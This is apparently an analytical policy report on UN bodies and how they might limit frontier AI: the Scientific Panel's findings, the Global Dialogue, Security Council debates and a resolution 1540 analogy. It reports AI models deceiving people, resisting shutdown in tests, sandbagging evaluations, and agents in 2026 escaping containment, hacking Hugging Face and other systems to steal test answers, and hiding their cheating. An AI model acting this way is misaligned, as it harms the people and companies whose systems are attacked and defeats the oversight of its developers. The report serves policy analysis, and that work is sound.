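Governments carried out two of the Advisory Body's proposals, the scientific panel and the policy dialogue. The UN General Assembly set up both on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote. Neither body can limit AI development. But governments are unlikely to agree on limits while they disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, so an assessment of the danger that they all trust could eventually matter more than another warning.

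### What resolution 79/325 sets up

The UN General Assembly gave the Panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Under Clause 1, they produce one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add thematic briefs when they see a need. They analyse existing research, so they depend on what developers and outside researchers have already measured. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who update the Assembly and hear its views up to twice a year.

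Clauses 2 and 3 govern who may serve. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their independence. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

The next five clauses create the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society that lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The Assembly listed seven subjects for it, including human rights, human oversight and the compatibility of national rules. A delegate could raise a pause under another subject, the development of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. But the Dialogue's stated purpose is to help AI serve the UN's development goals and to close digital divides, and one of the seven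 subjects is the development of open AI models. Most of this would encourage more AI development. Each Dialogue has its own two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

Clauses 9 to 12 cover training for poorer countries, staffing, funding and the future of both bodies. The UN Secretariat must support the two bodies within its existing resources, and the Assembly encourages voluntary donations. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and says it could not have done its work without them. When the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027, clause 12 allows it to decide whether the two bodies continue. Governments could therefore end or rewrite the Panel's mandate before its first members finish their terms.

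The resolution also keeps both bodies out of military matters. In the UN General Assembly draft of June 2025, this exclusion covered only the resolution itself, but by the draft of 17 July negotiators had extended it to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. The wording appears in the preamble, but the Panel treats it as binding. Its first report leaves out autonomous weapons, the one kind of AI that Guterres wants a treaty to ban, and the military aspects of chemical and biological risks. The exclusion is awkward for frontier AI because a bank and an army can use the same general-purpose model, and the Panel may assess the model but not the army's use of it.

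The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. They come from 37 countries, including Iran, Israel and Russia. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, the maximum allowed. As UN experts on mission, the members have promised not to take instructions from any government. Most are scientists, but Ressa, the co-chair from the Philippines, told reporters that the panel also included a philosopher.

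### How the members wrote their first report

The members first met in March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Ressa said they wrote it in about a month and a half, using figures through May.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its report as "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. Ressa called it "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The two descriptions don't quite fit together, because a minimum that every member accepted would need no disclaimer about endorsing every point.

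Still, 40 people from such different backgrounds probably did drop claims they couldn't agree on, and the most worried members may well hold more alarming views than those in the report. Ressa did not mention that the same process would also have removed the views of any members who think the dangers are exaggerated.

### What the Panel found

The Panel's members concluded that AI capabilities have been improving rapidly, and in some areas faster than before. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Panel also cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs, doubles every four to seven months. An agent that can do a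 one-hour task now would manage an 11-hour task in two years at the slower rate and a 64-hour task at the faster one.

High test scores do not by themselves show that a model is dangerous or useful. The members warned that a model may have memorised the answers to a published test. They also cited an older experiment in which AI agents beat human researchers at engineering tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often at eight-hour tasks.

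AI development is highly concentrated. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and everyone else 13. Private companies made 91% of these models. The Panel regards this concentration as a problem because most countries depend on systems that they cannot build or inspect. It would make a limit on development easier to apply, since two governments could cover 90% of that computing power. It also means that the other 191 UN members could do little without those two.

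The Panel found that AI models can systematically mislead people about their knowledge, plans or capabilities, and that some have done so in laboratory tests to avoid shutdown. Models may also recognise when they are being tested. They could then hide a dangerous ability by performing badly, either on a human's instructions or of their own accord, and so cross a capability threshold unnoticed. A compute cap avoids this problem because inspectors would count calculations instead of relying on tests of the model.

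The finding on control is the most important for anyone considering a limit. The members wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI "are lacking" and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey instructions. Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will stand either, but they can estimate how likely it is to fail. The Panel found that methods for assessing AI agents were too underdeveloped to provide comparable assurance. The General Assembly based its 1991 call for a driftnet moratorium on the lack of any proven way to prevent the harm fully. The Panel's finding would support the same argument about highly autonomous AI.

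The Panel reviewed existing studies, some of which came from the developers, and its members complained that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Governments can also disregard the Panel's findings. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy whose office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, therefore claimed too much when he said, according to the United Nations, that the report's findings were "independently verified, and impossible to set aside".

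### What it left unsaid about slowing down

The preliminary report does not call for slowing, pausing or capping AI development. It comes closest at the end of the section on AI agents, where the Panel wrote that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting should help ensure that societies "do not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken alone, that phrase would rule out developing as well as deploying a whole class of AI systems. But liability rules and incident reports would leave developers free to build such systems and answer for the damage later. The passage is best read as a request for safety standards, though its aim could justify something stronger.

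The rule against prescribing cannot fully explain this silence, because the Panel prescribes fairly often. Its members wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that general-purpose AI needs guardrails against inadvertent clinical use. They also assessed a ban on all access to generative AI for minors, writing that it would conflict with beneficial uses in education and healthcare and would not protect adults. If the Panel can list the drawbacks of a limit on use, it could also set out the advantages and drawbacks of a pause.

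We can only guess why it did not do so. The members may not have reached consensus on the idea. They also had only a few months and a mandate to review existing research, and no government had ever imposed a pause on frontier training that researchers could study. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait", UN News reported, but he was urging them to agree on shared rules and did not name any limit.

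Advocates of a pause can still use parts of the report. The Panel found that task-specific AI has measurable benefits. One system, for example, has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Developers could keep making such tools during a pause in frontier training. The Panel's members also warned that pure competition between companies and countries leads to a "race to the bottom", although they suggested coordinated action on shared standards as the remedy.

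An opponent of a pause could answer that more capable AI agents would speed up science. The Panel wrote in its executive summary that AI agents running automated chemistry laboratories had sped up materials discovery more than tenfold. Elsewhere in the report, the same figure refers to "data throughput", which is a much smaller claim, since a laboratory can collect ten times as much data without making ten times as many discoveries.

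### The brief on losing control

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief examines an incident between May and July in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got past their restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, with no human directing the individual steps.

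The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), applies the term "loss of control" to cases where people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI that acts on its own. This is a fairly low bar, because the loss need not be permanent. The Panel treats severe loss of control as a further danger and declines to estimate its likelihood or timing, but it refuses to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

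The Panel's default explanation for the incident is that basic cybersecurity was neglected and safeguards have not kept pace with capabilities. Its graver concern is that today's training methods may produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they are doing. Safety standards could solve the problem by requiring better isolation and monitoring if neglect was the only cause. But if training methods are also to blame, these measures would only contain the model, without correcting a fault that arose during its development.

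Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's reasoning on misalignment. A system that gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge will usually make fewer such mistakes as it improves. But a misaligned system, whose actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, may behave worse, because better planning helps it pursue that goal.

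This is probably the most useful thing the Panel has written from the point of view of supporters of a limit on development. It connects the danger to capability itself, so a limit on use would not remove the danger. But the argument applies only to systems that have acquired such a goal. Developers might learn to train agents that don't acquire one, and the Panel does not claim this is impossible.

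Most headlines picked up another line in the press release, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The press release bases this on the possibility that agents may come to understand today's safeguards and plan around them. That is a concern about the future, whereas "unravelling" implies that the model is already failing. The incident gives the word some support, because several layers of protection failed at once, but it was one incident at one company.

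The Panel made no recommendations in the brief. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny. The dpa-AFX headline, *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, goes further than the brief. The closest statement to such a call in the press release came from one member, Qinghua Lu, who said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

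The brief makes one politically significant suggestion, that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which in the UN is mainly the Security Council's job. On the day the Panel published, 22 countries declared on the sidelines of the Assembly that AI must remain under human direction. dpa-AFX reports that Guterres strongly supported the brief and noted the countries' call to explore an international institution that could enable verification. Unlike those governments, the Panel's scientists could not call for such an institution and could only describe why one might be wanted.

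### What the co-chairs say for themselves

Bengio and Ressa have made many statements that the other 38 members have not signed. The table compares the preliminary report with their remarks at the July briefing and with a comment by Ressa in Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026).

| Subject | What the Panel agreed | What a co-chair added |
|---|---|---|
| Overall danger | Serious risks and large benefits, with no verdict on the balance | Ressa: risks to societies, security and the human species are already "too high" |
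| AI that improves AI | Some forecasters expect AI-written code to speed up progress | Bengio: some people in the companies think AI could be designing its own successors in 18 months to two years, though he takes no view |
| Readiness | Governance and risk management lag behind capabilities | Bengio: "we're not ready" for the fastest scenario |
| If governments fail to act | No position | Ressa, "speaking not as a panel chair": journalists should take the matter to the people |

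None of these remarks is a call for a pause, either. Bengio did call for one by signing the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. That letter is good evidence of his view at the time, but not of the Panel's view.

At the July briefing, Bengio stressed uncertainty more than danger. He said progress might stall within a month or continue exponentially, so governments need policies that work in either case. Someone who favours a pause could argue that it would do little harm if progress is about to stop, since better models were not coming anyway, and would give governments time they badly need if progress is about to accelerate. The argument is weaker if models improve steadily and developers keep them under control, because a pause would then delay real benefits for no gain.

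### Geneva and New York

When reporters asked why the Panel recommended nothing, Ressa answered that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". Bengio said the Dialogue had a political mandate to find convergence among states. The resolution gives the Dialogue a weaker role than either of them described. It is a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing lessons, and the only document it has to produce is a summary by its two co-chairs, which binds no government.

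The first meeting, on 6 and 7 July 2026, was set to take place alongside the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit. The resolution sets out a plenary open to all participants, a session for senior government representatives, a presentation of the Panel's report and thematic discussions. With so much scheduled in two days, there is no time to negotiate a limit on anything. In late November, Guterres was still asking states for a framework to manage the risks of frontier AI, so the Geneva meeting evidently hadn't produced one.

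The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, and the Panel's next annual report will inform it, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page. The resolution requires more of this Dialogue than of the first, because the co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. These will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact.

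Common understandings are not rules, and governments could easily settle on training and access, which everybody supports. But governments will have to agree on the wording, which they don't have to do for a co-chairs' summary. A government that wanted the UN to mention capability thresholds could propose a sentence for the common understandings, such as a promise to meet if the Panel reports that AI has gained a specified ability.

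The Assembly will review the Compact in its session from September 2027 to September 2028. That timing is tight because, if the company forecasts that Bengio mentioned in July 2026 are right, what they predict will happen in the first half of 2028, during the same session.

### Could the Panel endorse a limit?

The Panel cannot recommend a limit without breaking its mandate. If it did, the recommendation would represent only the views of its 40 experts, since the report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN or of any government. But the IPCC has shown that a scientific body can do a great deal to support a limit without recommending one.

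United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people have often compared the Scientific Panel to the IPCC. The IPCC is also meant to inform policy without prescribing it. For example, governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to pursue efforts to limit global warming to 1.5 degrees, and they invited the IPCC to report on what that would involve. Its 2018 report found that in scenarios that met the goal with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. Guterres's deadlines for ending coal rely on that kind of calculation.

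A similar statement about AI might read: "If governments want humans to keep reliable control of AI agents, developers must not build agents beyond a certain level of autonomy until there is a way to control them." The Panel could write this without prescribing the goal itself. It has already supplied part of the reasoning by finding that reliable methods of control are lacking.

Governments have not agreed on a goal for AI comparable to the 1.5-degree limit on warming, and scientists have no way to convert such a goal into a numerical limit. Global warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so a temperature goal implies a carbon budget. Nobody has found a similar relationship between training compute and loss of control. The Panel could perhaps defend a condition, such as proof of reliable control before training, but a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would be little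 better than a guess.

At the July briefing, a reporter from the news agency AFP raised the opposite worry with the co-chairs. The IPCC had spent decades describing climate science, she said, "and it didn't work". Bengio replied that facts get distorted when people mix them with preferences, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. His answer explains why scientists should be careful, but it doesn't quite address her point that governments may ignore careful scientists.

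Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. This is slow and tends to soften the language, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a similar process for the AI panel. A separate advisory council would have approved each report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus, and could have changed the wording by the same majority. The Assembly created no such council, and nobody at the UN reviews or approves the Panel's findings.

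This freedom probably helped the Panel publish its brief only two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. AI changes so fast that this speed is likely worth more than having governments sign the brief. But any government can reply that it never agreed to the contents.

The Panel could go further than it has without any change to its mandate. It has said it is ready to take on tasks set by member states, so the Assembly could ask it to assess what a pause or a compute cap would achieve and what the drawbacks would be. The Panel could also do this on its own initiative, because clause 1 lets it decide when thematic briefs are needed. One of the subjects it has proposed for future briefs is how well different instruments for governing AI work, which would cover a pause.

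## AI as a threat to international peace: the Security Council debates

The Security Council is the only UN organ that could order every state to limit AI development. In September 2026, the Scientific Panel suggested that AI safety is becoming a matter of collective security, which would make it the Council's responsibility. The Council has held four high-level meetings on AI since 2023. Scientists and company executives speak at them as invited guests under rule 39 of the Council's rules of procedure, which is unrelated to Article 39 of the Charter, on threats to the peace.

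| Date | Chair | Briefers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | James Cleverly, British foreign secretary | Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 19 December 2024 | Antony Blinken, American secretary of state | Guterres; Yann LeCun of Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University |
| 24 September 2025 | Lee Jae Myung, president of South Korea | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal; Yejin Choi of Stanford University |
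| 23 September 2026 | Jean-Noël Barrot, French foreign minister | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face |

None of the four meetings produced a resolution or a presidential statement, which is a text that all fifteen members accept. In October 2024 the Council agreed on a presidential statement about scientific developments in general, but the statement set no rules for AI. Some members have also hosted informal "Arria-formula" meetings, which cannot take decisions. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists one on AI and disinformation in December 2023 and another on safe and inclusive AI in April 2025.

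### The first three meetings

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council in 2023 that the world could not trust a handful of big companies to guarantee the safety of systems that nobody fully understood. Lederer (2023) reported in *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted* that Clark thought the most useful step was to develop tests for AI's capabilities, misuses and safety flaws. When Clark (2023) published his remarks as *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, he named the political power that comes from AI development as his other main concern. His proposal stopped short of slowing AI development, but any rule against dangerous models would need tests like his to identify them.

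China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned governments against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Zhang also wanted people to keep the ability to press a stop button at critical moments. This is a safety standard for existing systems rather than a pause in development, and a company could meet it while training a larger model. Zeng, the other invited expert, suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI.

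By contrast, two speakers at the American meeting of December 2024 supported ideas that would have put more people to work on developing AI. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, favoured open models that anyone can adapt. Li called for public investment and a multilateral research institute that would set norms for responsible development, according to Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). Ecuador wanted an expert panel like the IPCC, and the General Assembly created one in a different form eight months later.

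South Korea's debate in September 2025 was the first in which members were asked directly what the Council itself should do. The United Nations listed the Council's "potential role" in managing AI's opportunities and risks among the subjects for discussion. The answers reported by the United Nations had little in common. Poland's president thought the Council could lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce limits on its use against people. Panama's foreign minister wanted an international framework covering development as well as deployment, but he did not say it should slow development. According to the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, Slovenia suggested regular briefings, and Guyana proposed that the Council use AI to monitor whether states carry out its resolutions. The think tank concluded that the Council needed a narrower focus if it wanted to do more on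 AI.

Bengio briefed the Council as an independent scientist. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he said that AI might surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that governments should plan for an irreversible loss of control even if the probability is small. He wanted much more safety research, and new technology for verification, because countries that don't trust each other will only accept agreements they can check. He and about 200 others, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, had called for international red lines that week, but he did not tell the Council where those lines should be. Red lines can forbid a use, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, or they can forbid building a system with some dangerous ability, so his briefing only hinted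 at a limit on development.

Choi, who teaches computer science, objected that much of the energy and investment in AI had gone into making models larger. She wanted researchers to find ways of building smaller models that learn from far less data. If they succeeded, there might be less reason to race for ever larger training runs. She asked governments to fund this research but did not propose restricting companies that kept scaling up.

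### September 2026

Unlike the Council's earlier meetings on AI, the French meeting responded to actual incidents. In his essay *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*, published by Le Grand Continent, Barrot (2026) recalled the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American company, to steal the answers to a test. Versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered another company's systems and tried to send out malicious code under false identities. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, judged the risk serious enough to raise there. Barrot added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every such incident.

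Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days. OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident in May, at the software library RubyGems, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude reached real systems during tests. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and read non-public files.

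Bengio spoke first, this time as co-chair of the Scientific Panel. He told the ambassadors that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He rejected the companies' common argument that each is trapped in a race with the others. "The race is not a law of nature," he said. "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He also called for licensing frontier AI.

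A licence to sell a finished model would be a safety standard, like the approval of a new drug, but a licence to train one could limit development, because a regulator could refuse it whenever the developer failed to show that the model would be safe. Bengio's request, combined with his remark about slowing down, went further than anything a briefer had told the Council before, though he was giving his own view and not the Scientific Panel's.

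Altman offered some support for Bengio's claim that companies can slow down. He said that OpenAI had slowed development on its own in the past because of safety concerns, as the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported in *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. Bengio is right that every company chooses to race, but the companies are also right that none of them can end the race alone. One company's restraint may not slow the frontier by much. If its closest rival is three months behind, a company that stops for a year delays the best available model by only about three months.

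Altman also asked for standards covering capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reports. He named two ways AI could go badly wrong: a complete loss of control, and a concentration of power that let one person, company or country impose its vision on others. He argued that governments should help set the rules because "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He pointed out that rival countries had cooperated over powerful technologies before, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A company could meet all of these standards and still train larger models as fast as it liked, which is a little surprising because Altman and Amodei had both called for slower development before the meeting, as ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) noted.

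*Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei repeated his appeal of 12 September for companies to slow down together, and promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make sure that each new technology it released was safe. He expected AI to reach what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre within a year or two, perhaps sooner. A coordinated slowdown would limit development, but he didn't ask the Council to order one. His promise also concerned the models Anthropic releases, whereas the summer's incidents had happened during tests.

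He wanted governments to begin with a set of narrow agreements. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) lists a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better evaluation and verification, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. The first is a limit on use, while the others are safety standards and the means of checking them. He considered misuse and loss of control serious enough that the Council, and not only ministries of economics or technology, should deal with them.

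Delangue, whose company had been the victim, was the least interested in restrictions. He asked for more transparency from the industry, but he saw the main danger in the unequal distribution of powerful AI between attackers and defenders, large companies and everyone else, and strong and weak countries. He also complained that coverage of another incident had frightened the public by describing AI in human terms and illustrating it with science fiction.

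Delangue had a good example to support wide access to AI models. Hugging Face had used AI to defend itself, and it chose a Chinese model because comparable American tools came with more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A safeguard that stops a model from helping a hacker can also stop it from helping the hacker's target. This is a problem for rules about what models may do, but less of a problem for a pause, which would leave both sides with the models they already had. Hugging Face's business is distributing AI models, so Delangue had a commercial reason to prefer wide access, just as Altman and Amodei had one to prefer standards that their companies could afford to meet.

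The permanent members who spoke after the briefers did not propose a limit either. Barrot wanted the international community to regulate AI, which he compared with the early atomic age. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with technology leaders that the world can't leave them to prevent catastrophes alone. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, addressed a halt most directly and rejected a global regulatory scheme. According to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, he said the speed of progress was no reason to stop AI's development or to restrict it with new global structures. The Polish broadcaster reported that the meeting produced no international agreement or common limit on the pace of development. Barrot nevertheless called the meeting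 the first step of a regulatory effort that would take time but was irreversible.

The Council returned to AI on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres repeated his request for a risk management framework and described three dangers to peace: AI on the battlefield, falsehoods that make agreement impossible, and "an uncontrolled race, driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry". Xinhua reported that he told members they had a special duty to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising the world. Slowing the race is one way to control it, but he complained mostly about its side effects, such as the rush for minerals and data centres' use of water and energy. Xinhua reported no decision by the Council.

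### What counts as a threat to the peace

To go beyond debate, the Council would normally start by finding under Article 39 of the Charter that AI threatens the peace. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, and its drafters left that judgement to the Council. In the case of Duško Tadić in 1995, the appeals judges of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the judgement is largely political, though the Council must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. No court routinely reviews these findings, so in practice the Council has wide freedom to make them.

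The Security Council has used its discretion to treat dangers that come from no particular state and involve no army as threats to the peace. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it applied that label to any act of international terrorism. In September 2014, it did the same for the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Nobody had started the epidemic on purpose, and most of the world had no cases, so a threat to the peace does not legally require an aggressor or a disaster that has already reached everyone.

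By this standard, the legal case for treating AI as a threat to peace is fairly strong. OpenAI's agents crossed borders, attacked a company partly based in France, and entered a computer system belonging to the Australian government. Bengio told the Council that they had done things that would be crimes if a human did them. The agents were after test answers, and hackers steal more valuable things every week without the Council getting involved. But Article 39 covers threats, and the incidents matter mainly as a sign of what more capable agents might do if developers can't contain them. The Scientific Panel has declined to estimate how likely that is, so members would have to act without knowing how large the danger is. They did the same with Ebola, although epidemiologists could at least count the cases.

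What the Council could do would depend on how it worded its finding. Before the September meeting, an unnamed European diplomat told Reuters that the heart of the matter was whether "algorithms interacting with each other" could one day trigger a war. The diplomat, quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip*, also said that such issues fall "squarely within the Security Council's mandate". Few would deny that an accidental war threatens the peace, but the obvious response is to keep such algorithms out of military command, which would limit their use and not their development. To justify a limit on development, the Council would have to find that making frontier models is itself the threat, or at least making models that nobody can reliably control.

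Even a finding that uncontrolled AI threatens the peace would not by itself limit AI development. The Council's Ebola resolution made such a finding without invoking Chapter VII. It asked countries to send help and lift travel restrictions, but ordered no one to act. The Council could similarly call uncontrolled AI a threat to the peace and then only encourage states to share safety research, which would draw press coverage but would not stop AI training.

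The Council has gone much further against single states, and once ordered something very close to a pause on development. In resolution 1696 of July 2006, it demanded that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment and reprocessing, "including research and development", and that the IAEA verify the suspension. It acted under Article 40, which allows provisional measures to stop a situation from getting worse while the Council considers its next step. The Council could use the same article to order a suspension of the training of certain models.

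The result is discouraging, however, because Iran kept enriching uranium even after the Council imposed sanctions that December. It went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013. Iran also had no veto, and all five permanent members wanted it to stop. An order to suspend frontier training would be aimed mainly at companies in two countries that could veto it.

### Resolution 1540

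The Council's best-known attempt to regulate a dangerous technology in every country is resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. A few months earlier, the world had learned that the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had been selling nuclear equipment and designs through a private network. The existing treaties were little use against him because they bind only states that have joined them, not private individuals, and Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

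The resolution works in four steps.

1. The Council affirmed that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and of the means to deliver them, is a threat to international peace and security. It then invoked Chapter VII.
2. It decided that no state shall support non-state actors who try to develop, acquire or use such weapons.
3. It decided that every state shall pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things. States must also keep account of the relevant materials, guard them physically and control their borders and exports.
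4. It set up a committee of its own members and called on every state to report to it within six months.

This required every UN member to pass laws addressing a security problem, without a treaty conference or ratification. The committee was supposed to last two years, but the Council has kept extending it, most recently until 2032.

Part of what Amodei wanted is already law. Resolution 1540 requires states to prohibit non-state actors from developing biological weapons by any means, including with the help of a chatbot. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its member states to develop such weapons themselves. A new ban on using AI for this purpose would change little for terrorists, who would already be breaking the law, but it could matter for AI companies if it made them responsible for refusing to help.

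### A resolution 1540 for frontier AI

The argument for copying the resolution is that the two problems are similar. In both, private actors can do enormous harm across borders, national laws differ, and a company could move to wherever the rules are weakest. A treaty on AI might take ten years and would not bind states that refused to sign. The Council can bind all 193 members in an afternoon if it agrees, and it would not need to inspect anybody itself. In such a resolution, the Council might find that frontier AI beyond human control is a threat to the peace, and decide that every state must forbid unlicensed training above 10²⁶ FLOP, make developers protect their model weights, and report to a committee within six months.

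Whether this would limit development depends on who counts as a non-state actor. Resolution 1540 defines the term as a person or organisation not acting under the lawful authority of any state. A weapons contractor working for its own government is outside the ban, so a company that trained a model under a government licence would presumably be outside a similar ban on AI. A close copy of the resolution for AI would therefore amount to compulsory licensing, rather like Bengio's proposal, and each government would decide how easily to grant licences. Governments could also keep building their own models. To bind the leading companies, the Council would have to specify what no licence may allow, such as training a model that its developer cannot show to be controllable. Resolution 1540 has no comparable provision, and it did not stop nuclear powers from improving their bombs.

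The veto is a major obstacle to limits on frontier training because they would apply to American and Chinese companies. All five permanent members could vote for resolution 1540 because it targeted terrorists and smugglers. The United States told the Council in both 2025 and 2026 that it rejects centralised control of AI. The permanent members might agree on something narrower, such as a duty to prevent the theft of model weights or to stop terrorists from using AI. Such measures would be worthwhile, but they would make existing models more secure without slowing the development of new ones.

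Security Council members have already had a similar argument about climate change. In December 2021, Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution asking the Secretary-General to treat climate risks as part of conflict prevention. It would not have limited emissions. Twelve of the fifteen members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it, arguing that climate change belongs in other forums.

Russia holds the same view about AI. At the 2023 meeting its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, doubted that the Council should discuss it at all. He thought the subject needed a debate among experts, which was already under way in specialised forums and might take several years. The Stimson Center reports that in 2025 Russia said work in the Council would duplicate the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the General Assembly's new mechanism on cyber security.

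The first half of this objection was reasonable in 2023, when the UN had no scientific body on AI and Council members were hearing about the risks from a company executive and a professor. It is weaker now that the Scientific Panel exists and has investigated the kind of incident that the Council discussed in September 2026. The complaint about duplication is also weak, because the Geneva talks concern weapons and the cyber mechanism was set up to deal with the conduct of states. Neither is an obvious place to discuss a civilian model that escapes from its own developer. The Global Dialogue could discuss such a case but cannot make decisions.

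A better objection is that the Council shouldn't make laws for the world. Several governments raised this in 2004, when UN members debated the draft of resolution 1540. India, which was not on the Council, was uneasy about the Council taking on the power to legislate. Pakistan, which was a member, pointed out that fifteen states do not represent the rest, and that five of them had kept their nuclear weapons and could veto any attempt to enforce their own obligations. It still voted for the resolution because there was an urgent gap to fill. The objection would be stronger for AI, because the two countries that dominate AI would be deciding what all the others may build. A rule that bound those two just as strictly would be easier to defend, but they would be much more likely to veto it.

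The Council would also have to define what it was regulating. Resolution 1540 could rely on lists of dangerous chemicals that treaty bodies had already drawn up, but no comparable list exists for AI. If the Council borrowed a compute threshold from national laws, any permanent member could veto each revision. The Council could let a technical committee make the revisions, but only if the permanent members trusted it with a power they have rarely given away.

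Resolution 1540 leaves enforcement entirely to national governments. Its committee reads reports and offers help, but it has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone. Two years after the resolution was adopted, about a third of UN members had not sent in a first report. Many were small countries with few officials and no weapons industry, for which reporting was mostly paperwork.

Patchy compliance would matter less for frontier AI, at least at first. A country without a large data centre could neglect its licensing law for years without consequence, because nobody can train a frontier model there. The risk is that a company would eventually build a data centre there because the law isn't enforced. Lax enforcement in the United States or China would be far worse, because it would immediately defeat the resolution's purpose. Under a resolution modelled on resolution 1540, each would rely on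 the other's officials to report violations, which neither is likely to accept without some way of checking.

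## Pause, guardrails and capability thresholds

For three years, Guterres had passed on AI developers' warnings to governments. In September 2026 some of those developers began asking for a slower pace, and he had to decide whether to pass on that request too. Altman, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google supported Amodei's proposal for a slowdown, according to The Tribune's *Can't afford to ignore their concerns*.

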